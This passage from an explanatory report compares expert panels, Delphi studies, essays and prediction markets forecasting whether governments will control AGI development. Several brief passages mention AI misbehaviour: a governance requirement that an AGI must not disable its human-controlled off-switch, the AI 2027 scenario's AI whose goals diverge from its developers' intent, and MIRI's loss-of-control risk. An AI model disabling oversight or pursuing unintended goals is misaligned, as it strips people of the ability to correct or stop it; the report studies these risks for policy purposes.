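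The institute corrected the wording after the criticism, and the report now says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The figure still indicates something about the panel's mood, but it isn't the probability of that scenario, so it can't be combined with the conditional forecast to calculate an overall chance of democratic backsliding.

The panel's question about AGI also depends on a future vote but avoids this problem, because panellists answer with a probability. In Wave 8, they estimated the chance that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's members will agree that AGI exists. The Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional at 90% or more of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation. Running it must cost no more than five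 times as much as the equivalent human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance. Assuming a majority does agree before 2100, experts gave a 25% chance that this happens by 2039 and a 50% chance by 2050. The superforecasters' median year was 2047.

Multiplying the experts' medians gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 40% chance by 2050. Since they also gave a 75% chance of a blocked release by 2034, most of them probably had systems well short of AGI in mind when forecasting government restrictions. A restriction could set a precedent for AGI, but the forecast doesn't cover whether it would last until then.

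The AGI dates may be too late. In the same wave, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete, with an 80% success rate, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. During the survey period METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Mythos, with more than seven months of the year left. Under the survey's definition, AGI could also exist for some time before most panellists accept that it does. LEAP is due to end more than 20 years before 2050, so the vote in that forecast is largely hypothetical.

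### How much of the variation is disagreement

Forecasts on a question can vary because each expert is unsure or because the experts disagree with one another. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* found that each source accounts for about half of the variation. LEAP can separate them because many of its questions ask for a range as well as a central estimate. The calculation combines the two as follows:

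total variance = average variance within each person's forecast + variance between people's central estimates

Suppose each expert's forecast of a date has a standard deviation of three years, and the experts' central dates also have a standard deviation of three years. The total variance is 9 + 9 = 18, which gives a standard deviation of about 4.2 years. If the experts then came to agree on the central date, the variance would fall by half, but the standard deviation would fall by less than a third, to three years.

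The panel's 25% and 75% dates for a blocked release are 2028 and 2034. That six-year range is closer to one typical expert's uncertainty than to the spread of the whole panel. If experts disagreed on this question as much as each was individually uncertain, the panel's range would be about 1.4 times as wide, or eight and a half years. This figure is rough because the published result comparing disagreement with individual uncertainty covers many questions, and because the dates aren't symmetrical around 2030.

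Discussion might reduce the disagreement, although it had little effect at the IAPS workshop. The experts' own uncertainty will probably shrink only when they learn something new, such as how the EU uses its powers under Article 93.

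## Delphi studies: what panels recommend and what they expect

The Millennium Project's *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence* summarises a Delphi study in which people from 65 countries judged how effective several international models for governing AGI would be. LEAP, by contrast, asks its panel what will happen.

### The Millennium Project's three phases

The Millennium Project, a network of futures researchers with more than 70 local groups, began by collecting the views of 55 AGI leaders on 22 questions, such as what enforcement powers a UN convention on AGI would need. Its report on this phase, *International Governance Issues of the Transition from Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2023), includes views from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. Some of the 55 gave interviews, some wrote answers, and the organisers took the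 views of the rest from statements already online. Nobody had to address every question, and Phase 1 is therefore a collection of arguments rather than a poll. It supplied the material for Phase 2.

The Millennium Project's *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024) reports the results of Phase 2, a real-time Delphi. Participants give ratings and comments in a single online questionnaire, rather than in the successive rounds of a conventional Delphi study. Until the deadline, they can return as often as they like to read other people's comments and change their own answers, and only their final answers count. This questionnaire was open from 15 November to 31 December 2023.

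The format saves time, but participants don't all see the same evidence. Someone who answers in the first week and never returns will miss most of the comments that someone joining on the last day can read. The published ratings are the final ones, so, unlike the IAPS workshop's results, they don't show how many people changed their minds.

The project's summary reports 335 participants. According to the full report, 338 people signed in, but only 229 answered any questions, and between 179 and 190 rated each governance model. The panel was much more international than CFR's, with 39% from Europe, 22% from North America, 19% from Latin America, 17% from Asia and 3% from Africa. The organisers recruited through their local groups and contacts, looking for diplomats, lawyers and ethicists as well as AGI experts. The list of participants also includes consultants and science fiction writers.

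Participants rated 41 possible requirements for governing AGI on a scale up to 10. Three-quarters gave a 9 or 10 to the rule that an AGI must not be able to disable its human-controlled off-switch or prevent human intervention, and 74% did so for the rule that it must identify itself as AI. Fewer participants rated enforcement powers this highly, with 47% giving a 9 or 10 to unscheduled inspections and 38% to the power to intercept chip sales and electricity for serious repeat offenders.

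These recommendations concerned only nonmilitary AGI, so they might not apply to a government project run by the military or an intelligence agency.

### How participants rated the five governance models

Respondents judged how effective each of five global governance models would be. The shares below come from the published answer counts.

| Model | Very high or high | 50/50 | Low or very low |
|---|---|---|---|
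| A body of governments, companies, academics and others, using narrow AI systems to carry out governance tasks | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| A UN AGI agency that leaves some functions to existing UN and trade bodies | 46% | 29% | 24% |
| Decentralised AGI that no one owns, emerging from many developers | 45% | 30% | 25% |
| The most powerful AI chips in a few internationally supervised centres, with equal access for treaty members | 42% | 23% | 36% |
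| A UN AI agency with one division for narrow AI and another for AGI | 41% | 33% | 26% |

The Millennium Project gives 51% and 47% for the top two models, apparently because it added rounded percentages. The rounding matters a little, because 90 of 179 people is barely a majority. The ranking isn't very reliable either. If separate random samples had rated the top two models, the standard error of the 4-point difference would be about 5 points. The bottom two models change places when ranked by average score, because supervised chip centres divided participants more than any other model did.

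The questionnaire left participants to decide what "effective" meant. One person might have assumed that every major country had joined the UN agency and judged whether it could then prevent accidents. Another might have given the same agency a low rating because they expected countries to refuse to join. The middle answer, "50/50", adds to the confusion because it sounds like a probability.

None of these figures estimates how likely a model is to come about. The percentages in the first column add up to more than 200% because participants rated each model separately and could approve of several. The list also leaves out a national government project and private companies under national regulation, which are among the main possibilities in the other exercises, so even likelihood ratings would have shown only which of these five models participants considered most likely.

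The ratings could still influence how AGI is governed. The Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly drew on the study when it asked Jerome Glenn of the Millennium Project to form and chair an expert panel on AGI. The study's ideas therefore reached the UN, but governments don't have to adopt them.

For Phase 3, Glenn and four others each wrote a scenario of AGI governance up to 2035. One of them, Ben Goertzel, runs SingularityNET, the company cited in the questionnaire as an example of decentralised development. The scenarios are still in peer review. The Millennium Project presents them as possible futures ranging from failure to success.

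### Strong agreement on what companies should do

For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues invited 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society to rate 50 statements about what companies trying to build AGI should do. Fifty-one responded in April and May 2023. On average, 85% agreed with each statement, and 4.5% of all ratings were disagreements. Agreement reached 98% for several practices, including assessing risks before release, testing for dangerous capabilities and letting outsiders audit models.

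Company staff agreed with the practices more strongly on average than academics or people from civil society did. But the staff answered as individuals and their opinions didn't bind their employers, so their agreement doesn't show that the companies would adopt the practices. It was also easy to agree, because respondents didn't have to choose between practices or say how much delay and expense they would accept. An employee could sincerely support outside audits and still expect the company to skip one if a rival was about to release a better model.

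Companies already did some of the things the statements described, so agreement and behaviour sometimes matched. But the survey can't show how often they would match in future, because Schuett and colleagues didn't ask for predictions. The practices with the weakest support included notifying other laboratories, letting them scrutinise one's work, and notifying a government before deploying a model, though even these had more supporters than opponents.

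### How wishes leak into forecasts

Wishful thinking is the tendency to consider an outcome more likely because one wants it. It is hard to detect when a questionnaire has only one question about each outcome, since a high rating could reflect hope, expectation or both.

Comments in the Millennium Project's study show how easily people mix what they recommend with what they expect. One participant gave a 10 to a proposal for spotting early signs of superintelligence, mostly because a high score would make discussion of it more likely. Tactical scoring like this would distort a forecast in the same way as wishful thinking. Expectations also affected recommendations. One comment explained that a proposal to put UN governance software in every AGI received only a 7 because it wasn't realistic. When asked how effective the decentralised model would be, several people said that such development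 would happen anyway.

Paired questions ask about each outcome twice, once for how desirable it is and once for how likely. Respondents can then record their hopes separately from their forecasts, and the organisers can compare the two. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) used such pairs in *Governing rapid technological change*, a study by the Finnish think tank Demos Helsinki and the University of Turku. They ran a policy Delphi, a variant that maps disagreements over policy instead of trying to resolve them.

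The researchers invited 203 experts on European AI policy in April 2024, and 29 took part. Twenty-two answered the first questionnaire, 19 answered the second, and 12 answered both. Most were academics, EU policymakers or staff of think tanks and other non-profit groups; only three came from industry. The researchers added new experts in the second round and didn't ask anyone to revise their first answers. The answers to the paired questions, which were all in the first round, are therefore closer to the results of an ordinary survey of about 20 people than to a conventional Delphi forecast.

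Respondents rated eight statements from 1 (very undesirable or very unlikely) to 5 (very desirable or very likely).

| Statement | Average desirability | Average likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| AI will develop too fast for governments over the next ten years, leaving gaps in regulation | 1.67 | 4.18 |
| Safety concerns will lead to severe restrictions on larger AI models in the next few years | 3.33 | 2.68 |
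| Robust global AI governance will exist by the end of the decade | 4.38 | 2.91 |
| The AI Act's risk-based approach will stay suitable as AI advances | 3.70 | 3.10 |
| EU regulation will hinder innovation and drive companies and workers abroad | 1.86 | 2.64 |
| Public digital infrastructure and open systems will be central to the EU's success in AI | 3.95 | 3.09 |
| The EU will set up citizen panels or similar bodies for AI governance | 4.14 | 2.82 |
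| The EU's AI Office will become a powerful enforcement agency within five years | 3.91 | 3.23 |

The statement most relevant to AGI concerns global governance through treaties or international bodies. Among respondents, 86% considered this desirable, but only 28% thought it likely by the end of the decade. Another 37% thought it unlikely, and the rest were neutral. CFR's respondents, answering a different question about 2035, also expected fragmented rules.

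Ojanen and colleagues describe the contrast as a gap between desirability and probability, and conclude that respondents saw global governance and citizen participation as the most improbable options. The averages don't quite support that conclusion, because respondents rated severe restrictions on large models and an exodus caused by EU regulation as less likely than either. An average of 2.91 is also very close to the neutral point. The size of the gap is hard to interpret because a 4 for desirability and a 4 for likelihood don't measure the same thing.

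Respondents weren't simply predicting what they wanted, since the statement they considered most likely, that AI will outpace governments, was also the one they liked least. But they didn't want EU regulation to drive companies away, and on average they expected that it wouldn't. That forecast may reflect sound judgement, but a panel with only a few people from industry had reasons to hope for this result, and Ojanen and colleagues acknowledge that the mix of respondents may have increased the panel's faith in regulation.

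Wishful thinking can raise a panel's forecast for a policy even when the panel, on average, favors the policy but doesn't expect it. Suppose five panelists who badly want a global treaty give it a 40% chance, and five who are indifferent give it 20%. The average forecast is 30%, so the panel appears to want the treaty without expecting it. But if the indifferent group is right, wishful thinking has raised the average by 10 points.

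Organisers can look for this pattern by checking whether the people who want an outcome most also give it the highest probability. Even if they do, that wouldn't prove wishful thinking. They might be diplomats who know that negotiations are going well, or they might have come to support the treaty because they thought it was achievable. Averages like those in the table can't show the pattern, because it depends on how each person answered both questions.

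### Where the European experts agreed and disagreed

The panel agreed most strongly about enforcement. In the second round, 80% disagreed that the EU should continue to rely on industry to regulate itself. One respondent said companies had broken a promise to give the UK early access to models for testing. A larger share, 84%, considered adequate resources for the AI Office and national authorities important for keeping AI regulation up to date.

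Respondents agreed less on whether the EU should regulate the chips and computing power behind AI (58% supported this) and on whether international cooperation should focus on the safety of frontier systems. Some worried mainly about near-term harms to society, such as concentrated corporate power, and others about threats to human survival.

Respondents rated broad cooperation through the UN as the least important of five forums for global AI governance. In the Millennium Project's study, however, 46% gave a UN-led model a high rating for effectiveness. The two studies asked different panels different questions, which may explain the apparent tension. People who doubt that the UN is an important forum today could still think that a new UN agency with real powers would work.

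### The MIT and Queensland estimates of catastrophic harm

A team led by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland asked experts directly for probabilities. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2026, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks between September and November 2025. They used the usual Delphi method, and about 79% of the experts completed all three rounds.

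For each risk in their area of expertise, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it could cause over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or a global collapse of democracy. The experts did this once assuming that governments and companies continue as they are, and once assuming that they make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

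| Risk | Chance of catastrophic harm, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Power centralisation: AI concentrates power and resources in certain groups | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics: an AI race leads developers or states to release unsafe systems | 16.6% | 7% |

The 18% isn't the chance that a few companies or governments will control AI. It is the chance that such a concentration of power will cause catastrophic harm by 2030. Treating concentration as something that either happens or doesn't, these two very different forecasts give the same result:

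0.90 × 0.20 = 0.18

0.30 × 0.60 = 0.18

One possibility is that power will almost certainly become concentrated, but that this probably won't lead to catastrophe. The other is that concentration is much less likely but more dangerous. The study can't distinguish between them.

Saeri and colleagues didn't ask how likely each scenario was, so neither column is a complete forecast. If the two scenarios were equally likely and covered every possibility, the overall chance of catastrophe from power centralisation would be 14.5%. But governments could do far more than the mitigation scenario assumes, and its brief description left each expert to imagine a different set of policies.

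Mitigation cuts the estimate for competitive dynamics by more than half, but the estimate for power centralisation by only about two-fifths. Starting estimates can't explain this contrast. Saeri and colleagues caution that risks with higher starting estimates have more room to fall, but power centralisation started slightly higher than competitive dynamics. One expert argued that power centralisation persists because the organisations developing AI are often best placed to capture its benefits. The mitigation scenario may also make a race look easier to stop than it is, because it assumes that governments and companies all take sensible precautions, and the main difficulty in a race is getting rivals to do so.

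The panel also estimated the risk from governance failure, which MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* defines as regulation and oversight that fail to keep pace with AI. It put the chance that this failure would cause catastrophic harm under business as usual at about 14%. The experts assigned most of the responsibility for addressing AI risks to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. But Saeri and colleagues warn that competition gives companies reasons to avoid costly precautions and to lobby for weaker rules.

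The panel's estimates are probably less reliable than the contrast between the two risks. The panellists were specialists in AI risk rather than proven forecasters, and some had nominated themselves. In earlier research, subject experts often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters did. Saeri and colleagues report that their panel's estimates broadly match those on forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude, a standard loose enough that 18% would match 2%.

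## Predictions by individual authors and by prediction markets

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, predicted in 2024 that the US government would be running an AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He reasoned from what AI might soon be able to do to how Washington would respond, rather than questioning a panel or counting past cases. Three later accounts take a similar approach and reach conclusions ranging from a national project to a worldwide halt. Users of betting and forecasting sites have estimated the chance that the government will take control of an AI company.

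### From alarm in Washington to a government project

Aschenbrenner's argument, which he made in the essay series *Situational Awareness*, has five steps:

1. Companies build AGI later this decade, and superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, follows quickly.
2. Superintelligence changes the balance of power between countries.
3. By 2026 or 2027, the Pentagon and Congress are asking whether the United States needs a government-led programme.
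4. Washington commits itself fully, and the project is running by 2027 or 2028.
5. The project takes over the frontier research that private companies now do separately.

The fourth step is the weakest, since some government involvement is a much safer prediction than a single project. Officials could accept the first three steps and still choose export controls, defence contracts or security rules for private laboratories. They could also threaten a company without taking over its work, as the Pentagon did in early 2026 when it raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, against Anthropic in a contract dispute. Aschenbrenner left some room for these alternatives. Users of Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events, quoted him as saying on a podcast that "the national security state is going to get involved" and that this could take several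 forms, including nationalization.

A chain of plausible steps can seem more certain than it is. Aschenbrenner describes five steps leading to a government project. If each has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of a project coming about this way is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. One could also start for other reasons, such as a major cyberattack.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues published in 2025, begins with similar assumptions about AI but ends with the US government working closely with the leading developer instead of replacing it. AI agents begin to automate AI research in 2027, and progress accelerates sharply as each generation helps to build the next. The United States and China enter an arms race, and the US government increases its oversight. By 2027 or 2028, AI does most cognitive work, and there are worrying signs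 that its goals differ from those its developers intended.

Almost everything in this scenario depends on the first step. If automation speeds up AI research only a little, or doesn't begin until 2032, other companies have time to catch up and Congress to legislate. There may then be no single leading developer for the government to work with.

People who expect AGI soon can disagree about what the government will do. Aschenbrenner thinks rapid progress will push the US government into leading a project, while four participants in the IAPS workshop thought a slow-moving government might not organise one in time. The partnership in *AI 2027* falls between these views, because officials in a hurry can rely on a company that already has the researchers and the chips. It would meet the IAPS definition of a government-led project only if the government gained enough control.

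In June 2025, *Forecast AI 2027* (ChristianWilliams, 2025) announced a series of Metaculus questions based on the scenario, prepared with input from the scenario authors' group, AI Futures. The questions cover AI capabilities, the race with China and government oversight separately, so a forecaster can agree with the scenario's authors about how fast AI will improve and still expect little government involvement.

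### Control by degrees

Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke of the research group Convergence Analysis replied to Aschenbrenner in 2024. They agree that the government will get involved for national security reasons, but they consider a new Manhattan Project unrealistic. They expect "soft nationalization", in which the government gains control of private laboratories through a growing number of partial measures.

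They argue that private American companies lead in AI and will be among the first to build systems that matter for cyberwarfare and autonomous weapons. The US government is determined to stay ahead of its rivals in military technology, so it will want more control over these companies. But a full takeover would remove the competition that helped create their lead, and it would meet legal and political resistance. Partial measures can meet most of the government's needs with fewer drawbacks, so officials will add them as concerns grow and nationalize a company only as a last resort.

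Cheng and Katzke list 13 groups of possible measures, many of which have precedents. The government could station staff permanently in AI laboratories, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does with its resident inspectors. It could appoint directors or executives, as it did at the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2008. It could also require approval for large training runs, vet customers, or become the only legal distributor of the most advanced systems.

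Part of their case against full nationalization is the size of the companies. Microsoft, Google and Meta were each worth more than $1 trillion, and their AI laboratories work closely with the rest of the business. These are good reasons to doubt that the US government will buy Google, but weaker reasons to doubt that it will buy a stand-alone developer such as Anthropic.

The claim most likely to be wrong is that partial measures will satisfy the government in nearly every scenario. Inspectors and licences might seem adequate to officials who worry that criminals will use AI to write malicious software, but they might not if officials believed that China was six months from superintelligence. Cheng and Katzke accept that the government could eventually choose total nationalization, and they don't think anyone can yet predict the outcome with confidence.

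Their prediction is also hard to prove wrong. The measures range from reporting requirements to merging the main AI teams into a federal agency, so almost any increase in government involvement would fit. A combination of the stronger measures might amount to a government-led project as IAPS defines it. But the prediction would also fit if officials only visited the laboratories, asked for regular updates and kept their legal powers in reserve, which outsiders might never find out.

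### Four trajectories and how one can lead to another

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) mainly describes possible futures. It uses four trajectories to organise about 400 research questions, and rates how dangerous each trajectory would be. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risk of human extinction from AI.

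| Trajectory | What happens | Main weakness | Risk of losing control of AI | Risk of war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light-Touch | Companies lead, with little government intervention | Governments are unlikely to stay out as AI becomes strategically important | High | Mid |
| US National Project | The US government races to build advanced AI and control its development worldwide | It must keep its lead and turn it into a decisive advantage without causing a catastrophe | High | High |
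| Threat of Sabotage | Countries slow AI by threatening to disrupt each other's projects | They must be able to see and reach those projects | Mid | High |
| Off Switch and Halt | Countries build the means to stop dangerous AI development, then use it | Enough governments must agree | Low | Low |

The sabotage trajectory requires unusually narrow conditions. Security must be strong enough to keep advanced models away from terrorists but weak enough for rival states to observe and disrupt the work. Projects are probably visible today because frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips, but they could become harder to detect if training needed much less hardware.

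Barnett and Scher recommend the halt. They expect AI to surpass the smartest humans in the 2020s or 2030s and believe that developers have no reliable way to control such systems, so they consider the risk of catastrophe unacceptable on any of the other three trajectories. Their recommendation depends most on the belief about control, because someone who expects researchers to solve that problem in time could accept the rest of their argument and still prefer a national project.

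The likelihood of the halt depends mostly on whether governments agree to it, and Barnett and Scher don't claim that they will. In June 2026, Metaculus users gave a 9% chance that the United States and China would agree to limit frontier AI development before 2029. Barnett and Scher could accept that figure and still recommend the halt, because their argument is about what would prevent a catastrophe.

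They have seen no credible account of how the light-touch approach could last, and they call a US national project one of the most likely variations on the current course. They therefore agree with Aschenbrenner and with Cheng and Katzke that government involvement will grow. These authors disagree mainly about how far it will go and how soon.

The trajectories can also follow one another. For example, companies might lead until 2028, the government might then start a national project, and a frightening incident might lead to a halt in 2031. The probabilities that each occurs at some point can therefore add up to much more than 100%.

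Aschenbrenner's prediction is the easiest of the four to check, because it names an outcome and a date. If no government AGI project exists by the end of 2028, he was wrong. *AI 2027* also gives dates, but it is a detailed scenario, so it can be wrong on many points and still be right about the general course of events. Cheng and Katzke predict a direction but give no date. Barnett and Scher's main conclusion is a recommendation, so events can't refute it in the same way.

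### How a price becomes a probability

On Kalshi, an American exchange where people bet real money, traders can buy contracts on whether the US government will take control of an AI company or project before 2030. A Yes contract pays $1 if that happens and nothing if it doesn't. PredictMarketCap (2026) listed the price at 37 cents on 18 March 2026, and Octagon AI later reported 40 cents.

Someone who believes the chance is 50% would expect to gain 10 cents on each contract bought for 40 cents. Their purchases push the price up, while people who think the chance is below 40% push it down by betting on No. If traders have good information and enough money, the price should settle near the probability that the evidence supports, which is why people read a price of 40 cents as a 40% chance.

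Even a single market's prices imply a small range of probabilities. Octagon AI listed Yes at 40 cents and No at 62 cents, so buying both would cost $1.02 and certainly pay $1. Buying No at 62 cents is equivalent to selling Yes at 38 cents, so the implied probability was between 38% and 40%.

Forecasters on Metaculus enter probabilities without staking money, unlike traders on Kalshi. Metaculus publishes a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. An expert with excellent information gets no extra weight in that median, whereas on Kalshi they could place a larger bet. The median also prevents a rich person with poor judgement from dominating the forecast.

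### Thin markets and distant dates

A market price is a good summary of opinion only if enough people trade. Octagon AI reported a total volume of 419 contracts for the Kalshi market. Each contract pays $1, so the two sides together had put up at most about $419. The price fell from 43% to 34% on 16 April 2026 and returned to 43% two days later. No known news explains either move, and one person with modest savings could have caused both.

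According to The Nation's *How Prediction Markets Are Taking Control of Everything*, monthly trading on prediction markets rose from $1.2 billion in early 2025 to more than $20 billion in January 2026, but very little of that money was bet on who will control AI.

Some of the other forecasts come from very few people. On Metaculus' *Will any of these AI companies be nationalized before Jan 1st 2030?*, two forecasters put the chance of "hard" nationalization of at least one frontier AI company at 40%. Manifold's *By what year will the first AI lab be nationalized* had three traders in January 2025. Its figures rose from 31% for 2030 to 50% for 2031 and stayed at exactly 50% for every year to 2035, probably because nobody had traded those options.

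A market's price can also stay the same because traders haven't returned to update it. Traders on Manifold's *Will any of the below AI companies be nationalized* put the chance of "soft" nationalization at 78% in September 2025, and CoinRithm's page of the same name listed it at 78.6% in June 2026. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic took place between those dates. Traders may have thought the dispute didn't change the odds, but there were only about a dozen of them, and they may not have been paying attention.

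Other markets did react to that dispute. In Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, Alexander, the *AI 2027* co-author, looked at how two of them moved after the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. One market's estimate of the company's value when it goes public fell from about $550 billion to $475 billion and recovered within a day or two. On the other, the chance that Anthropic would reach a valuation of at least $500 billion in 2026 fell from 90% to 76%, then rose to 83%. Alexander concluded that the label had little lasting effect on the markets, although the second had regained only half its loss. Both markets concern the company's value, so neither shows whether the chance of a government takeover had changed.

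Distant dates cause a different problem, because a trader has to wait years for the payout. Suppose a trader is sure that the true chance of a takeover is 40% and could earn 4% a year elsewhere. In April 2026, a dollar payable at the start of 2030 would be worth about 86.5 cents to this trader. The most they would pay for each contract is:

Yes: 0.40 × 86.5 = 34.6 cents

No: 0.60 × 86.5 = 51.9 cents

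Paying 51.9 cents for No corresponds to a Yes price of 48.1 cents, so the trader would not trade at any Yes price from about 35 to 48 cents, even if certain that the right figure was 40. The range narrows if the exchange pays interest on the money it holds. It also shifts a little because a Yes outcome would pay out early.

The wait is much longer for Metaculus' *Will the research group that is responsible for developing the first AGI* (2021), which asks whether that group will be part of a government project. The question accepts forecasts until the end of 2039 and is scheduled to resolve at the end of 2099. No money is at stake, but forecasters have little reason to keep researching a question that may resolve after they die.

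### Traders' own interests

Some people know more than the public because they help to make the decision. The Nation reports that an account on Polymarket, another large prediction market, turned about $33,000 into $400,000 by betting on the removal of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, shortly before US forces seized him. Insider bets can make a price more accurate just before an event, but they are much less useful for forecasting a takeover several years away, because officials may not have considered it yet. They also give officials a financial reason to favour one decision over another. Kalshi bars people with material non-public information from trading on its AI-control market, but this may be hard to enforce.

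Other traders may have reasons to pay more than they think a contract is worth. An investor who would lose heavily if the government took over Anthropic might buy Yes contracts as insurance, paying 45 cents even if they think the chance is 35%. A campaigner might buy them to raise the price, then quote it to make a takeover look likely. This would cost very little in a market with a total volume of 419 contracts.

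Traders also have an interest in how others report the outcome. The Nation reports that bettors pressed an Israeli reporter, Emanuel Fabian, to change his account of a missile strike because the wording affected their bets, and one threatened his life. A market on nationalization could create similar pressure. Manifold's question about the year of the first nationalization, for example, depends partly on whether leading news networks use that word.

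The exchange's own reading of the rules matters too. Kalshi cancelled and refunded bets on the removal of Iran's leader, Ali Khamenei, after US and Israeli strikes killed him, because it said it didn't allow betting on death. Its AI market requires "operational control", a term that leaves room for argument. If a clear takeover had a 30% chance, and there were a further 20% chance of a disputed case that Kalshi was equally likely to settle either way, a fair price would be:

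0.30 + (0.20 × 0.50) = 0.40

A price of 40 cents would then be correct, but the chance of a clear takeover would be only 30%.

### Why 13% and 40% can both be right

The 13% that IAPS cited in 2025 for a government AGI project and Kalshi's 40% are forecasts of different events, so they don't necessarily conflict. Several other forecasts that seem to be about government control also concern different events.

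| Forecast | Event | Deadline | Condition | Latest figure found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, government project | The group that develops the first AGI is part of a government project | Scheduled resolution in 2099 | Someone develops AGI | 11.2%, October 2025 (94 forecasters) |
| Metaculus, control | The US government controls any US AI company or project | Before 2029 | None | 23%, June 2026 (111 forecasters) |
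| Kalshi, as reported by Octagon AI | The US government takes operational control of any private AI company or project | Before 2030 | None | 40%, spring 2026 (419 contracts) |
| Manifold, hard nationalization | The US government gains majority ownership and voting rights, or comprehensive control, of any frontier AI company | By 1 January 2030 | None | 47%, September 2025 (9 traders) |
| CoinRithm, soft nationalization on Manifold | Federal oversight of any frontier AI company includes at least two of three kinds of control | By 1 January 2030 | None | 78.6%, June 2026 (12 forecasters) |

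Kalshi's event doesn't require AGI. If the US government took over the operations of a small company that makes software for military drones, the answer would be Yes, even if Google built the first AGI years later without any government control. If a new federal laboratory instead built the first AGI and the government never took over a private company, that would count as a government project on Metaculus, but Kalshi's answer would be No.

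A single forecaster could therefore agree with both figures. Suppose they give a 40% chance of a takeover before 2030. They think the first AGI has a 20% chance of coming from a government project if there is a takeover, and a 5% chance if there isn't:

(0.40 × 0.20) + (0.60 × 0.05) = 0.11

The result is 11%, almost the same as the Metaculus figure from October 2025. The conditional probabilities are invented, but they are plausible because the government might take over a minor company, or return control before anyone builds AGI.

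Metaculus forecasters may also define a government project narrowly. In October 2024, Metaculus showed an 89% chance that the group behind the first AGI would be part of a for-profit corporation and a 10% chance that it would be part of a government project. These add up to 99%, as if the two hardly overlapped, although a company working under a government contract could count as both. If forecasters did not count such companies as government projects, their 10% is more comparable to the 8% that the IAPS workshop gave to government laboratories and nationalization than to the 34% it gave to all government-led projects.

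Small changes in wording can affect the answer in less sensible ways. In December 2024, the Metaculus forecast that the first AGI would come from a "nationalized organization" was 12%, 2 points higher than the forecast for a government project. It shouldn't be higher, because a nationalized organization would seem to be one kind of government project. But the difference is small, and different people answered the two questions.

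The two forecasts about control of any AI company have more in common. Metaculus' *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025) stood at 20% in November 2025 and had reached 23% by June 2026. Its deadline is a year earlier than Kalshi's. A 23% chance over the two and a half years to the end of 2028 is equivalent to about 10% a year, and one more year at that rate would raise it to:

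1 − (0.77 × 0.90) ≈ 31%

That reduces the gap from 17 points to 9, which is no larger than the unexplained swings in Kalshi's price. The remaining 9 points could disappear if forecasters expected the risk to rise as AI improved. They would need to put the chance of a takeover in 2029 at 22%, assuming none had happened earlier.

Soft nationalization gets the highest figure partly because its criteria are easy to meet. Manifold lists measures similar to Cheng and Katzke's, grouped under management, operations and finance, and one measure from each of two groups is enough for a Yes. For example, the answer would be Yes if the government stationed permanent staff with broad oversight authority at Anthropic and made the company follow stricter cybersecurity rules, even though the company would still decide what to train and release.

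A government could also own only part of an AI company. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) discussed the prospect of American taxpayers becoming shareholders in AI companies. A separate Kalshi contract counts direct share ownership, and some rights that convert into shares, as taking a stake. A 5% holding could satisfy such a contract without giving the government any operational control. On Manifold, ordinary shares would count towards soft nationalization only if they carried more than 25% of the votes, though special shares with a veto over major decisions would also count.

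Wording and dates don't explain every gap. In September 2025, traders on Manifold's *America Nationalizes Major AI org before 2029* gave a 23% chance that the federal government would own or control a major AI laboratory by then. That same month, traders in another Manifold market gave a 47% chance of hard nationalization by the start of 2030. If both markets were about the same event, these figures would imply a 31% chance of a takeover during 2029, assuming none earlier, compared with about 8% a year until then. The second market covers more companies, but it also requires majority ownership or comprehensive control. Each market had nine traders, and the simplest explanation is that the two groups were different people with different opinions.

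## The factors experts cite, and how the events of 2026 bear on them

Forecasters who disagree about the governance of AGI mostly cite the same causes. Six come up repeatedly: rivalry between the United States and China, the speed of AI progress compared with the speed of government, accidents and security incidents, political ideology and the state's technical capacity, cost, and whether frontier capability stays with a few developers or spreads. Experts sometimes agree on whether a cause makes government control more or less likely and disagree only about how much. In other cases, they disagree about which effect it has.

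The IAPS workshop, the CFR survey and LEAP's Wave 9 had all finished by mid-June 2026. In the following months there were break-ins by AI agents, a voluntary accord at the White House, talks between the United States and China, and an election that changed control of Congress. These events provide a first, limited test of the experts' reasoning.

### Rivalry with China

Most arguments for a government project rely on rivalry with China. A government that thinks AI could decide a war has good reasons not to leave AI development to companies. According to *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, officials might fear that an adversary will steal the models, or that companies will be too slow to develop military capabilities. Aschenbrenner also expects national security concerns to draw the government in, as do Cheng and Katzke.

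Experts disagree more about the effect on international rules. The US and China may each fear that the other will cheat on an agreed limit and pull ahead, and most CFR respondents expected a conflict between them to fragment the rules. Brandt and Segal add that an outright conflict would probably speed up AI development and prevent the two countries from reaching an agreement. But the US and China have the most technological and political power, which helps explain why respondents saw a deal between them as the most likely route to a binding framework.

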